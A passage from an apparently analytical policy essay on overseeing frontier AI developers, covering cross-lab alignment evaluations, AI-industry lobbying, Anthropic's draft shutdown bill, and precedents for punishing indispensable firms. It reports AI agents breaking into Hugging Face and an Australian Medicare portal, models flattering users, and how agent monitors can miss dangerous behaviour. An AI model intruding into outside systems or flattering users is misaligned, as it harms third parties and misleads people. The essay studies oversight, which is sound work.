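Rivals provide numbers for comparison, and they can also examine each other's models because they have the staff, the computing power and a commercial reason to notice flaws. The company that finds a problem may also have a stake in the developer's success. Amazon reported the Fable 5 jailbreak even though it was an investor in Anthropic.

OpenAI and Anthropic tried a more organised version in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's side, which covered four OpenAI models and two of Anthropic's own. For much of the work, Anthropic used a version of Claude as an automated auditor, which invented difficult situations and held long conversations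 with each model. Another copy of Claude then scored how the model had behaved, usually with the model's identity hidden.

None of the models seemed severely misaligned. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 matched or beat Anthropic's best models on most of the tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help simulated users who wanted to cause harm. Every model except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy, flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. Anthropic's praise for o3 is credible partly because the company had no commercial reason to flatter a competitor.

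Bowman and colleagues warn that the scores are meaningless as absolute values because they depend heavily on a fairly arbitrary set of 250 starting prompts. But clear differences between models usually reflected real differences in behaviour. This is yardstick comparison in practice, because every model received the same prompts, so their difficulty largely cancelled out. The judge could have introduced correlated error, since a Claude model might overlook a fault it shared with other Claude models, and hiding the models' names would not prevent this.

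OpenAI's tests produced a different ranking. OpenAI (2025) found that Anthropic's models were very good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. They did slightly better than o3 in one such test, but worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. On a set of factual questions, they refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more things up. A regulator who saw only one company's tests would have had a narrower view of both companies' models.

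The exercise mostly confirmed known problems and widened the range of tests. OpenAI writes that the weaknesses Anthropic found in its models "generally align with our own active research priorities". It also valued some unusual scenarios that it had not prioritised, including some in which a model might report wrongdoing. An outside overseer could still have learned a lot, because it could check a company's own account against a rival's published findings.

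The exercise left out much of what an overseer would want to see. The companies tested models already on sale, and Anthropic could not use tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning. Both relaxed some of the filters around their models, so the results don't show how the finished products would behave. They exchanged findings before publication, which reduced misunderstandings but gave each company a chance to ask for gentler wording. By the time the results came out, OpenAI had released GPT-5, which the tests didn't cover. Anthropic later withdrew the special access after a dispute over its terms of use, according to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*.

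A law could require developers to test each other's models regularly and to provide the access needed, but how well this worked would depend on the number of developers. Two companies that test only each other have a reason to be lenient, since a harsh report may bring a harsh one in return. With three, the regulator could have A test B, B test C and C test A, so that no company tests its own tester, although all three could still agree to be lenient. With five or more, the regulator could also change the assignments every year or give the same model to two rivals and compare their findings. A single merged developer would have no rival to test it, and any outside testers would need the staff and equipment that rivals already have.

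### Who found the incidents of 2026

In June and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running internally broke into other organisations' systems. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little or no human help. One incident affected Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Another affected an Australian government website with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

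| | Hugging Face | Australian Medicare statistics portal |
|---|---|---|
| When it happened | 9 to 13 July | 19 June in Australia, 18 June in the United States |
| Who found it | Hugging Face | OpenAI, in a later review |
| When OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible | 20 July | By 12 August |
| When the affected organisation learned | By 16 July, from its own monitoring | OpenAI sent an email on 10 September, and staff saw it on 11 September |
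| When authorities learned | Hugging Face had told law enforcement by 16 July | The prime minister's office and national cyber officials learned nine days after the email |
| When the public learned | 16 July for the breach, 21 July for OpenAI's role | After the prime minister's office had learned, at a press conference in New York |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and analysed it mostly with its own AI tools, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It didn't know who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were behind the breach, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI had only just found out itself. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the programmer Simon Willison writes that OpenAI realised this on 20 July, when it contacted Hugging Face about what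 looked like a separate problem and discovered that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

One OpenAI agent had been in Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days before its main burst of activity, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026). Hugging Face found the problem within about a week, but OpenAI did not recognise the activity as its own until a week after it had ended. An overseer that relied on what OpenAI knew would have learned of the problem later than Hugging Face did.

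The Medicare incident took much longer to come to light. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI began an extensive review of its models' past activity after the July incidents. Its security team had recorded the Australian breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed that gap to "validating and investigating the facts". Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the delay and the way OpenAI had delivered the news.

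OpenAI had sent its message to the agency's inbox for security tips from the public. Emails and text messages that the government later released to parliament show that staff found it in a routine check about a day and a half after it arrived and began testing the claim the following Monday. The news did not reach the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute until nine days after the email, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. OpenAI accounted for 83 of the roughly 92 days between the breach and that point, and the Australian government for the other 9.

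Having fewer developers to oversee would not obviously have helped. Both cases involved one company, and a regulator watching only that company would still have missed the breaches without access to OpenAI's internal records. If an embedded evaluator had seen the security team's findings as they came in, Australia could have been warned about four weeks earlier. To catch the breach in June, the evaluator would have needed a system that flagged the agent's behaviour at the time. An ordinary notification rule with a short deadline and a named contact would have removed much of the remaining delay, and such a rule is no harder to write for fifty developers than for five.

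A small field helps investigators find out who is responsible for an incident. When Hugging Face announced that an unknown AI agent had attacked it, officials could have asked each frontier developer to check its own systems, which is quick if there are only four or five. But capable open-weight models make the list of suspects much longer.

Having several developers helps in a different way, because an overseer can learn from an incident at one what to look for at the others. OpenAI's review after July uncovered the Medicare breach and also found that its models had contacted several other Australian government sites, though this contact seems to have been harmless. A regulator could have ordered every other developer to carry out the same review, and had some reason to do so. A Google Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test in May 2026, according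 to *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, from the Ukrainian regional news site bzh.life, which is a weaker source than the others.

These are also only the incidents that somebody found. Hugging Face had good monitoring, and OpenAI looked back through its records because it already knew it had a problem. A smaller organisation with poor security might never notice an intrusion, and a developer with no earlier scandal might never look. An overseer therefore can't tell from the record how many similar events took place, or whether they were more common at large developers than at small ones.

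### Counting agents instead of companies

OpenAI's review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and at that volume the number of companies seems less important. An agency with 22 staff-years for one developer has about 40,000 working hours a year, which would allow about a seventh of a second per run to examine even one billion runs.

Agents that are still working present the same difficulty. Anthropic has reported about 30,000 agents running at once. If they ran nonstop all year, they would work about 263 million hours. With the 22 staff-years available per developer in the smaller field, each hour of an inspector's work would have to cover about 6,600 agent-hours. With the 2 staff-years per developer in a field of twelve, it would have to cover about 73,000. The smaller field leaves each inspector far less to cover, but still more than anyone could read.

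The advantage also shrinks if the total amount of AI activity stays the same. Suppose four developers run 30,000 agents each, or twelve run 10,000 each, for a total of 120,000 either way. After learning how each company works, the agency in the earlier example has 88 staff-years left for the four developers or 24 for the twelve. That is one staff-year for every 1,360 agents with four developers and one for every 5,000 with twelve. With four developers, the agency therefore has eleven times as much staff time per developer but only 3.7 times as much per agent. If the four companies then grew to run 3.7 times as many agents, the per-agent advantage would be gone.

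Overseers therefore have to rely on software that flags suspicious behaviour, and on samples. The number of runs they need to sample depends little on the developer's size. Suppose a dangerous kind of behaviour occurs in one run in a million, and inspectors recognise it whenever they see it. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one example, they must examine about three million runs picked at random, whether the developer has a hundred million runs or ten billion. Checking four developers this way takes about 12 million runs, compared with about 36 million for twelve, so on this calculation having fewer developers reduces the work.

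But a random sample can reveal a problem only if it includes the system where the problem occurs. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was an internal one without the usual safeguards of public models, so a sample of ChatGPT conversations would not have revealed the incident. A developer may have one set of agents writing software, another running experiments, and a third taking part in safety tests, each with different permissions, and an overseer would need a separate sample for each set. If two developers merge but keep all their models and internal projects, the overseer needs as many samples as before. That number falls only if the merged company replaces some of those systems with shared ones.

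The same applies to the software that monitors agents. An inspector could test a developer's monitor by introducing bad behaviour and seeing whether the monitor reports it. That takes far less time than reading the agents' work, and the effort depends mainly on how many different monitors are in use. Twelve developers that bought the same monitor might take less time to check than four that had each built several of their own. But if the shared monitor failed to recognise some kind of dangerous behaviour, all twelve developers would report finding none, and their agreement would make the result look more reliable than it was.

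## Whether concentrated industries gain more influence over their rules

Olson's argument implies that an industry will lobby more as it becomes more concentrated. The small-numbers claim also requires the extra lobbying to win the industry more favorable rules at the public's expense. Economists have fairly good evidence that mergers increase lobbying, but they know much less about whether the lobbying wins such rules.

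### Lobbying after mergers

*Political Power and Market Power* (Cowgill, Prat and Valletti, 2024) followed about 15,000 American-registered companies, mostly publicly traded, from 1999 to 2017, and matched each company's mergers with its federal lobbying reports and campaign contributions. A merged company would normally spend more than either of its parents did, so the study compares the combined spending of all the companies that eventually merged, before and after the merger, and allows for their combined revenue. If one company spent $200,000 on lobbying and the other $100,000, the merger counts as raising lobbying only if the new company spends more than $300,000.

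On this measure, the average merger raised lobbying spending by about $140,000 a year. But whatever prompted a merger might also have prompted the lobbying. The study's second method therefore relies on merger waves within industries. A company that earns most of its revenue in an industry going through a wave is more likely to merge, whatever its own political plans. Comparing companies by their exposure to these waves gives a larger increase of roughly $300,000 a year. Cowgill and colleagues estimate the overall rise at 15 to 35 per cent of what merging companies usually spent on lobbying.

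Mergers also led companies to start lobbying. Only 8 per cent of companies lobbied at the beginning of the period, and by the first method, a merger made a company about 1.5 percentage points more likely to set up its first lobbying department. The effects were stronger for large companies and for mergers within one industry. Trade associations also spent $300,000 to $420,000 more a year for each merger in their industry. Campaign contributions rose only slightly, and not all the estimates were statistically significant.

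The study's explanation for the increase differs from Olson's. When two rivals benefit from the same rule, competition between them passes part of the gain to their customers. A merged firm keeps more of it and will pay more to get the rule. In the simplest version of the model, a regulator can raise demand for the industry's product by an amount R, for example by taxing a substitute. Moving away from the rule it would otherwise choose costs the regulator wR²/2, where w measures how much it cares about that rule, and the firms' lobbying has to make up for this cost. If A stands for the size of the market, the regulator chooses

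R = 4(A − 1)/(9w − 4) with two competing firms

R = (A − 1)/(2w − 1) after they merge

With A and w both equal to 2, the merger raises R from 0.29 to 0.33 and lobbying by 36 per cent.

The model assumes that both firms want the same rule. Cowgill and colleagues acknowledge that a merger between firms lobbying against each other would end that fight and could reduce total lobbying. Frontier developers disagree about regulation, so a merger between them could raise or lower total lobbying.

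This working paper has not been peer reviewed. One weakness of its second method is that new regulations and new technology can set off merger waves and could also increase lobbying directly. The bigger limitation is that the study measures spending but doesn't identify which rules the companies wanted, whether they got them, or whether those rules harmed anyone. Equitable Growth's *New research suggests connections* adds that a lot of lobbying goes unreported, and that a more powerful company may gain influence in ways that never appear as lobbying.

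However, a 2023 study by McCarty and Shahshahani, cited by Cowgill and colleagues, found no strong relationship between how concentrated an industry is and how concentrated its lobbying is. This is compatible with the finding on mergers, since a merger can change how particular firms lobby without explaining much of the difference between industries such as airlines and furniture makers.

### Lobbying alone or together

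Bombardini and Trebbi (2011), in *Competition and Political Organization*, found that firms in concentrated industries more often lobby alone, although Olson's argument suggests they would cooperate. They collected American lobbying reports on trade policy for 1999 to 2001 and matched nearly 3,450 companies and associations to their industries. They then calculated how much of each industry's lobbying individual firms paid for and how much went through trade associations. Individual firms paid for a larger share in industries where the four largest firms produced more of the output.

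Firms also did a larger share of their lobbying individually in industries whose customers could not easily switch between products. Going from high or medium substitutability to low raised that share by 18 to 27 percentage points on the statistical model's underlying scale, but by only about 4 to 6 points in observable shares. Bombardini and Trebbi explain this with tariffs. A firm gains from a tariff on imports of its own product only if its customers don't switch to another domestic product when the price rises. Otherwise, the firm prefers a tariff that covers the whole industry, and an association is the natural body to ask for one.

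Firms may also lobby less effectively on their own. In an earlier working paper, Bombardini and Trebbi found that industries that lobbied through associations got more protection from imports. They leave the reason open, and industries with a good chance of success may have been more willing to form associations. But this result is hard to reconcile with the view that concentrated industries get what they want because they are concentrated.

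Researchers can look up how much tariff protection an industry received. There is no such number for AI safety rules, and most of them apply to every large developer, so a developer that lobbies alone may still benefit all of its rivals. Influence was also hard to measure in research on European privacy law. *David and Goliath* (2019) found that industry groups had far more resources than civil society groups, but cautions that resources don't show how a group uses its power or how that affects policy. The European Union adopted its strict General Data Protection Regulation in 2016 despite heavy lobbying by technology companies, and nobody knows how much stricter it would have been without that lobbying.

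### AI companies' political spending and its results

The effect of concentration is hard to isolate in the AI industry. Dickinson cites work that attributes the risk of capture in high-technology industries to fast innovation and information asymmetry as well as concentrated resources, and frontier AI has all three. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with policy experts to examine the channels of industry influence. Interviews can identify where experts expect pressure, but they can't measure how much it changed a rule. The study also predates most of the lobbying and legislation discussed here.

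Since then, AI companies have become major spenders in elections, though they don't all support the same side. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Meta put $65 million into its own political effort, then withdrew $25 million before the midterm elections, according to a post by the journalist Teddy Schleifer that thezvi reproduces.

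Even after the refund, Meta's $40 million is more than 130 times the $300,000 a year that the average merger in the study added to lobbying. A merger between frontier developers would probably add more than that, because the companies are so large, but they already have enough money for any campaign they think worthwhile. Their political division matters more, because if Anthropic merged with a company that funds the other side, the new owner would have little reason to keep funding both.

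The spending has had mixed results. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterms, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. The companies didn't necessarily waste their money, since many things decided the election and some of the candidates they supported may have won. But AI has become a prominent issue, and politicians take more risk in favouring an industry when voters are watching.

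Federal preemption offers a longer record. In June 2025, Amodei opposed a Republican plan to ban state AI laws for ten years, calling it "far too blunt an instrument", as Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push to stop states* reports. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July. Opponents of state laws then had more success with the president. A draft executive order of November 2025 called for a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court, partly on the ground that they interfere with interstate commerce. Transformer's *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI preemption* notes that Andreessen Horowitz had published a very similar idea in September. The resemblance suggests influence, but lawyers have made commerce arguments against state laws for well over a century, and officials could have thought of this one themselves. The draft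 blamed the state laws on a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy", so by then both sides were accusing each other of capture.

The president signed a version of the order in December, but industry groups kept losing in legislatures. The Computer and Communications Industry Association asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law in May 2026, but he signed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

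In Congress, the main House bill has moved away from the industry's position. The first version, which Obernolte and Trahan circulated in June 2026, would have stopped states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). Their FRONTIER Act of July instead barred new state duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan announced a further change that would let states keep laws stronger than the federal one. If a few well-funded companies could reliably get the terms they wanted, the bill would probably have moved the other way.

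### Anthropic's draft bill

The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in autumn 2026 is the best-documented example of a frontier developer writing its own rules. Politico published the draft on 16 October, and Anthropic confirmed the same day that the draft had come from the company.

Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government could stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. BusinessToday's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that the danger would also have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to order the shutdown, and no other federal agency could halt the model's development, release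 or internal use on its own.

Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how hard this would be. The Commerce Secretary would have to sign a detailed case explaining how and when the model could cause a catastrophe, and prove that no milder measure would work. The judge would decide the matter afresh, without deferring to the department's expertise. An order would expire after 45 days, and the government would have to prove its case again to renew it. If a developer needed six months to fix a dangerous model, the government would have to win about four times.

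Wiblin also doubts that a credible 10 per cent chance of human extinction within a year would qualify, because the draft requires a risk that is "present or impending". The draft might let a judge stop a model that was about to kill 51 people but not one with that risk, even though a 10 per cent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 million deaths on average. This kind of standard suits dangers that develop visibly, such as a leaking chemical tank, better than it suits AI development, where the best time to stop a training run may be months before anyone can say how the finished model would cause harm.

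The draft bill would have overridden the main duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws. Another clause mentioned state orders to halt a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. As written, this clause had no effect because the drafters had not connected it to the part of the bill that overrode state law, but Wiblin thinks they intended it to remove states' power to issue such orders. He suggests that state attorneys general should at least be able to petition the Washington court as well, so that California could act if the Commerce Secretary refused to.

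The strongest argument for the high bar in Anthropic's draft bill is that the government might misuse a lower one. The Pentagon stopped using Anthropic in February 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, and the order against Fable and Mythos followed in June. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, thinks that even someone who takes safety seriously could justifiably support limits on emergency shutdowns if they distrust the executive. thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes him as calling the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act in important ways. Bullock also credits the bill with better access for auditors.

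Fear of political abuse can explain a court hearing, but it doesn't require the hearing to come before the shutdown. Distrust of Washington also doesn't explain taking powers away from the states. Wiblin says that a company worried about a rogue president should want California to keep its authority.

The draft also seems to conflict with Anthropic's earlier position. In June the company wrote that Congress should override state laws only with a federal regime at least as strong as the strictest measures in its own framework. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, argued that the draft was weaker than the framework and so did not meet Anthropic's own condition. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) concluded that the company had put its business interests ahead of its concern for safety, and warned that passing a weak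 law now could prevent a stronger one later.

Anthropic's Cimino replied on 18 October that the high bar was meant to guard a substantial power against abuse, but that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". He added that the draft would leave export controls in place, so the government would presumably still have had the tool it used in June. On state law, he promised new wording to clarify the states' role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. He also said Anthropic would reconsider the harm threshold, which it had copied from California law, and look for ways to stop developers from seeking out lenient evaluators. Wiblin notes that none of this would let a state halt a model itself.

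Anthropic publicly retreated from the draft's main limit on state law within about six weeks, when Amodei called for a federal floor on 30 November. The criticism probably contributed, but Democrats had also won Congress in the meantime, and a bill that overrode state laws had become harder to pass. Lawmakers also had other texts to choose from. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* mentions a Senate draft by John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz in addition to the FRONTIER Act.

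Critics could respond only because someone gave the text to Politico. Otherwise, some of its wording might have reached a committee draft without anyone outside a few offices knowing its source. The episode is reassuring about what happens when a company's proposal becomes public, but there is no way to tell how many similar proposals stay private.

### How the state laws changed

State legislation also became weaker as politicians revised it, though the developers disagreed about whether there should be laws at all. California's SB 1047 would originally have created a new agency and let the attorney general sue a careless developer before any disaster occurred. In August 2024, State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, removed the agency and limited the power to sue, partly in response to Anthropic's suggestions. Anthropic then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.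 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53. An earlier version required outside audits, but legislators dropped that requirement before the final vote. Anthropic endorsed the bill, while some industry groups continued to oppose it, and Newsom signed it in September. Illinois later required audits even though California had not.

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Industry groups lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul against it. Before signing it in December, she negotiated amendments that removed the ban, cut the maximum fine to $3 million and brought the text much closer to California's law. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result.

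These events look more like regulatory capture than the failed attempts at preemption do. In both states, a politician weakened a bill after companies complained, and some of the largest companies then supported the weaker version. But legislation usually involves compromise, and there were good reasons for some of the changes. For example, a developer that reports to several states may do so more reliably if the states ask for the same information. Both laws also still impose duties that much of the industry had tried to prevent.

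### A test for capture

Showing that a rule is the product of capture requires showing that it departs from the public interest, that industry pressure caused the departure, and that the industry gains from it. A company's support for the rule is weak evidence of any of these. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a rule is the product of capture. If the leading company would support 90 per cent of captured rules and 60 per cent of other rules, learning that it supports this one should raise their estimate only to 39 per cent. Suppose instead they learn that an agency weakened the rule after a private meeting with the company and gave no reason. If that happens with half of captured rules but only a tenth of other rules, their estimate should rise from 30 to 68 per cent. These figures are invented to illustrate why the history of a rule's text is usually better evidence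 of capture than a list of its supporters.

| Provision | Does it depart from the public interest? | Did industry pressure cause it? | Who gains? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High bar for stopping a model, in Anthropic's draft | Probably, although some protection against political abuse is reasonable | A developer wrote it, but Congress has not adopted it | Every covered developer |
| Limits on state law, in Anthropic's draft | Probably, unless the federal duties are at least as strong | A developer wrote them, but some members of Congress wanted limits anyway | Developers that operate in many states |
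| Harm threshold of 50 people or $1 billion | Disputed, since serious incidents can fall below it | Hard to tell, because California's legislators had already adopted it | Developers whose incidents fall below it |
| Governor's changes to the RAISE Act | Disputed, since the law is weaker but closer to California's | Plausible, though the governor may have wanted consistency | Every covered developer |
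| Letting stronger state laws survive, in the FRONTIER Act | No obvious departure | No, since industry groups wanted a single national standard | States that want stricter rules |

The RAISE Act changes are the strongest candidate for capture in the table, because they became law and followed a lobbying campaign. To confirm capture, one would need to know what Hochul would have signed without industry lobbying. Her office's internal drafts might help, as might a comparison with bills she amended when no rich industry cared about the outcome. The first two rows describe an attempt to get favourable terms that has so far failed.

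The harm threshold shows why it can be hard to trace a provision's origin. Thezvi calls it a compromise between people worried about catastrophes, who wanted it lower, and companies that wanted it higher. The June version of the House bill used the same numbers before Anthropic's draft became public. A provision can begin as a concession to industry and later become the neutral default that everybody copies. Nobody then needs to lobby for it, so a search for recent lobbying would find none.

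The accusations against Anthropic also differ in who would gain. Karpf argues that the company wants government to require testing and auditing practices it already follows, which would give it an advantage over rivals that don't. That could be true of the draft's duties to test and report. But the high bar for shutdowns and the limits on state law would help OpenAI, Google and Meta as much as Anthropic, so they are a poor way to hurt competitors. This is closer to the pattern that *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* describes, in which large technology firms have rarely lobbied for new regulatory barriers against competitors in recent decades.

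None of these cases shows that the number of developers made the difference. The Computer and Communications Industry Association represents technology companies, many of which train no frontier models, and it has pressed for preemption more consistently than Anthropic has. The 2025 attempt to ban state AI laws also had supporters well beyond the frontier developers. A country with twenty frontier developers might still have faced the same campaign, backed by a larger association.

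## Whether a government can punish a developer it depends on

Even an honest government may be unwilling to suspend a developer that has become indispensable. If the developer expects officials to back down, a harsh penalty in the statute gives it little reason to obey.

### When a developer believes a threat

Suppose that breaking a safety rule would bring a developer $1 billion and that a suspension would cost it $10 billion. A developer that cared only about money would obey if it put the chance of suspension above 10 per cent. That chance depends on whether the overseer would notice the violation and whether the government would then suspend the developer. Threatening suspension benefits the government because it may prevent the violation, but carrying out the threat after a violation means losing the developer's service. Officials may still do so to end a continuing danger or to make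 the next threat more believable, but the greater the loss, the less likely this is.

To put a rough number on the cost, let v be the value of a service to its users for as long as the suspension lasts. The firm supplies a share s of the service, and rivals can replace a fraction a of what it supplied. Suspending the firm then costs

v·s·(1 − a)

In one invented case, the firm has 25 per cent of the market and rivals can replace 80 per cent of its output, so the loss from suspending it is 5 per cent of v. In another, the firm has 50 per cent of the market and rivals can replace only 30 per cent of its output, so the loss is 35 per cent of v. The loss is seven times as large in the second case, although the firm's share is only twice as large, mainly because the firm is harder to replace. If rivals could replace 90 per cent of the second firm's output, the loss would fall to 5 per cent of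 v.

The number of firms still matters, because more rivals usually means more spare capacity. Suppose there are n equal firms and each can quickly raise its output by a fraction g. If the government suspends one, the cost is

v·(1 − g(n − 1))/n

until the rivals can replace everything, after which it is zero. If each firm can expand by 20 per cent, suspending one of two firms costs 40 per cent of v, one of three costs 20 per cent, and one of four costs 10 per cent. With six firms, the other five can cover the whole gap.

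AI developers may have more spare capacity than this suggests. Many rent their chips from cloud companies, which could let rivals use a suspended developer's chips. But a hospital that has tested its software with one model can't safely switch to another overnight, and a rival with plenty of chips may not have a good enough model. A suspended developer therefore becomes easier to replace over time. A government could let users switch gradually before a suspension takes full effect, though a dangerous model would stay in use during the transition. It could also require critical users to keep a second supplier ready, which would make the threat of suspension more believable before any developer broke a rule.

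The formula counts only lost services. Officials deciding whether to prosecute a large company have also worried about jobs, investors and the wider economy.

### KPMG, HSBC and Boeing

In the three best-known American precedents, prosecutors first used a deferred prosecution agreement. They filed a criminal charge but promised to drop it if the company met certain conditions for a set period.

| | KPMG | HSBC | Boeing |
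|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Sold fraudulent tax shelters from 1996 to 2003 | Let drug cartels launder money and broke US sanctions | Deceived the aviation regulator about flight-control software on the 737 MAX, two of which crashed, killing 346 people |
| First agreement | 29 August 2005 | 11 December 2012 | 7 January 2021 |
| Payment | $456 million | About $1.9 billion | About $2.5 billion, including a criminal fine of $243.6 million |
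| Officials' stated reasons | Protecting innocent workers and others from the effects of a conviction | Cooperation and reforms, along with the risk to jobs and the economy | The misconduct was not widespread, and senior managers had not assisted it |
| Outcome | A judge dismissed the charge in January 2007 | A judge dismissed the charges in December 2017 | A judge dismissed the charge in November 2025, after a further agreement |

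KPMG's case followed the collapse of another auditor, Arthur Andersen. In 2002 prosecutors charged Andersen with obstructing justice by destroying documents about the energy company Enron. Clients left, and about 28,000 people lost their jobs, which Justice Department officials called "collateral damage", according to The Spokesman-Review. The collapse reduced the five largest accounting firms to four. The Supreme Court overturned Andersen's conviction in May 2005, too late to save the firm.

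Three months later, KPMG admitted to a fraud that had cost the United States at least $2.5 billion in taxes. In the IRS's *KPMG to Pay $456 Million for Criminal Violations* (2005), Attorney General Alberto Gonzales says that the agreement protects innocent workers. Rediff (2005) reported that he also mentioned the economy at a news conference, where he and other officials avoided comparisons with Andersen. But he insisted that no company was too big to prosecute.

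Concern for KPMG's survival probably explains much of the decision. It is less certain that the small number of auditors mattered. CorpWatch's opinion piece *KPMG Partners Lucked Out* claims that the government didn't dare charge the firm because too few large auditors would have remained. If the four had been equal in size, KPMG's collapse would have left each of the other three with a third more work. The worry is plausible, but Gonzales's stated concern for workers would have applied equally to a company with fifty rivals. The audit regulator, the PCAOB, did say on the day of the agreement that it remained confident in KPMG's audits of public companies (*Board Issues Statement Regarding Oversight of KPMG*).

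After what had happened to Andersen, KPMG still feared even a small chance of indictment. Under pressure from prosecutors, it stopped paying the legal fees of former partners accused of the fraud, and a judge later dismissed the charges against 13 defendants because of that pressure. The threat of prosecution can therefore work even when a government is reluctant to destroy a firm, because the firm may give in even if it thinks ruin is unlikely.

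HSBC is the clearest example of officials holding back for fear of the consequences. Lanny Breuer, who ran the Justice Department's criminal division, said the aim was not to bring the bank down or put thousands of people out of work. On 6 March 2013, Attorney General Eric Holder told a Senate committee that some banks were so large "that it does become difficult for us to prosecute them" when a charge might harm the economy. In May he said people had misunderstood him and that no bank was too big to jail. But in 2016 Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee reported that the department's leaders had rejected their own staff's recommendation to prosecute HSBC, and that British officials had warned of the effects on the financial system.

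Officials feared that HSBC's failure would hurt the banks that were supposed to replace it. By the formula alone, HSBC would appear safe to prosecute, because it supplied only a small share of American banking. An AI developer's failure could similarly spread through the companies that built its data centres. But a few weeks' suspension might not bankrupt a developer, and its rivals would probably gain customers.

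Some of the danger to HSBC also depended on governments, because officials decide whether a convicted bank keeps its licence. In 2014 the bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty to breaking American sanctions, agreed to pay almost $9 billion and lost the right to process some dollar payments for a year. It survived because regulators let it keep its licence. Officials could similarly decide in advance which of a developer's services would continue after a conviction.

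Fear for the company's survival explains the Boeing case less well. The government bought aircraft from Boeing, and airlines had few alternatives, since Airbus, its only large rival, had a backlog of orders that would take more than a decade to build at its 2024 pace. But the reasons prosecutors gave for deferring prosecution in 2021 concerned how far the misconduct had spread. In January 2024, two days before the deferral agreement expired, a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight. The Justice Department concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement, and in July the company agreed to plead guilty. Prosecutors were unlikely to have sought a conviction if they thought it would destroy Boeing, though they may have expected the Pentagon to keep buying from the company even after a conviction.

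Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea agreement that December, partly because of its terms for choosing an independent monitor. In May 2025, under a new administration, the department agreed to drop the charge if Boeing paid or invested about $1.1 billion more. It said this would secure immediate benefits and avoid the risk of losing at trial. O'Connor doubted that this served the public but thought he lacked the authority to refuse, so he dismissed the case in November. The victims' families challenged the dismissal in an appeals court. Boeing's importance to the country may have influenced the second agreement, but officials didn't give that as their reason.

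### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

The government's reliance on an AI developer became an issue in 2026, when Anthropic refused to lift two limits on military use of Claude. The dispute was between a supplier and a customer, so it is an imperfect test of whether a regulator could enforce a safety rule. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes the events in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

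Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. That autumn the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but refused to let Claude be used for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, because it didn't believe Claude was safe for either.

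On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" in a meeting with Amodei, but said he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop the department, its partners and other agencies from working with it. Or he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs.

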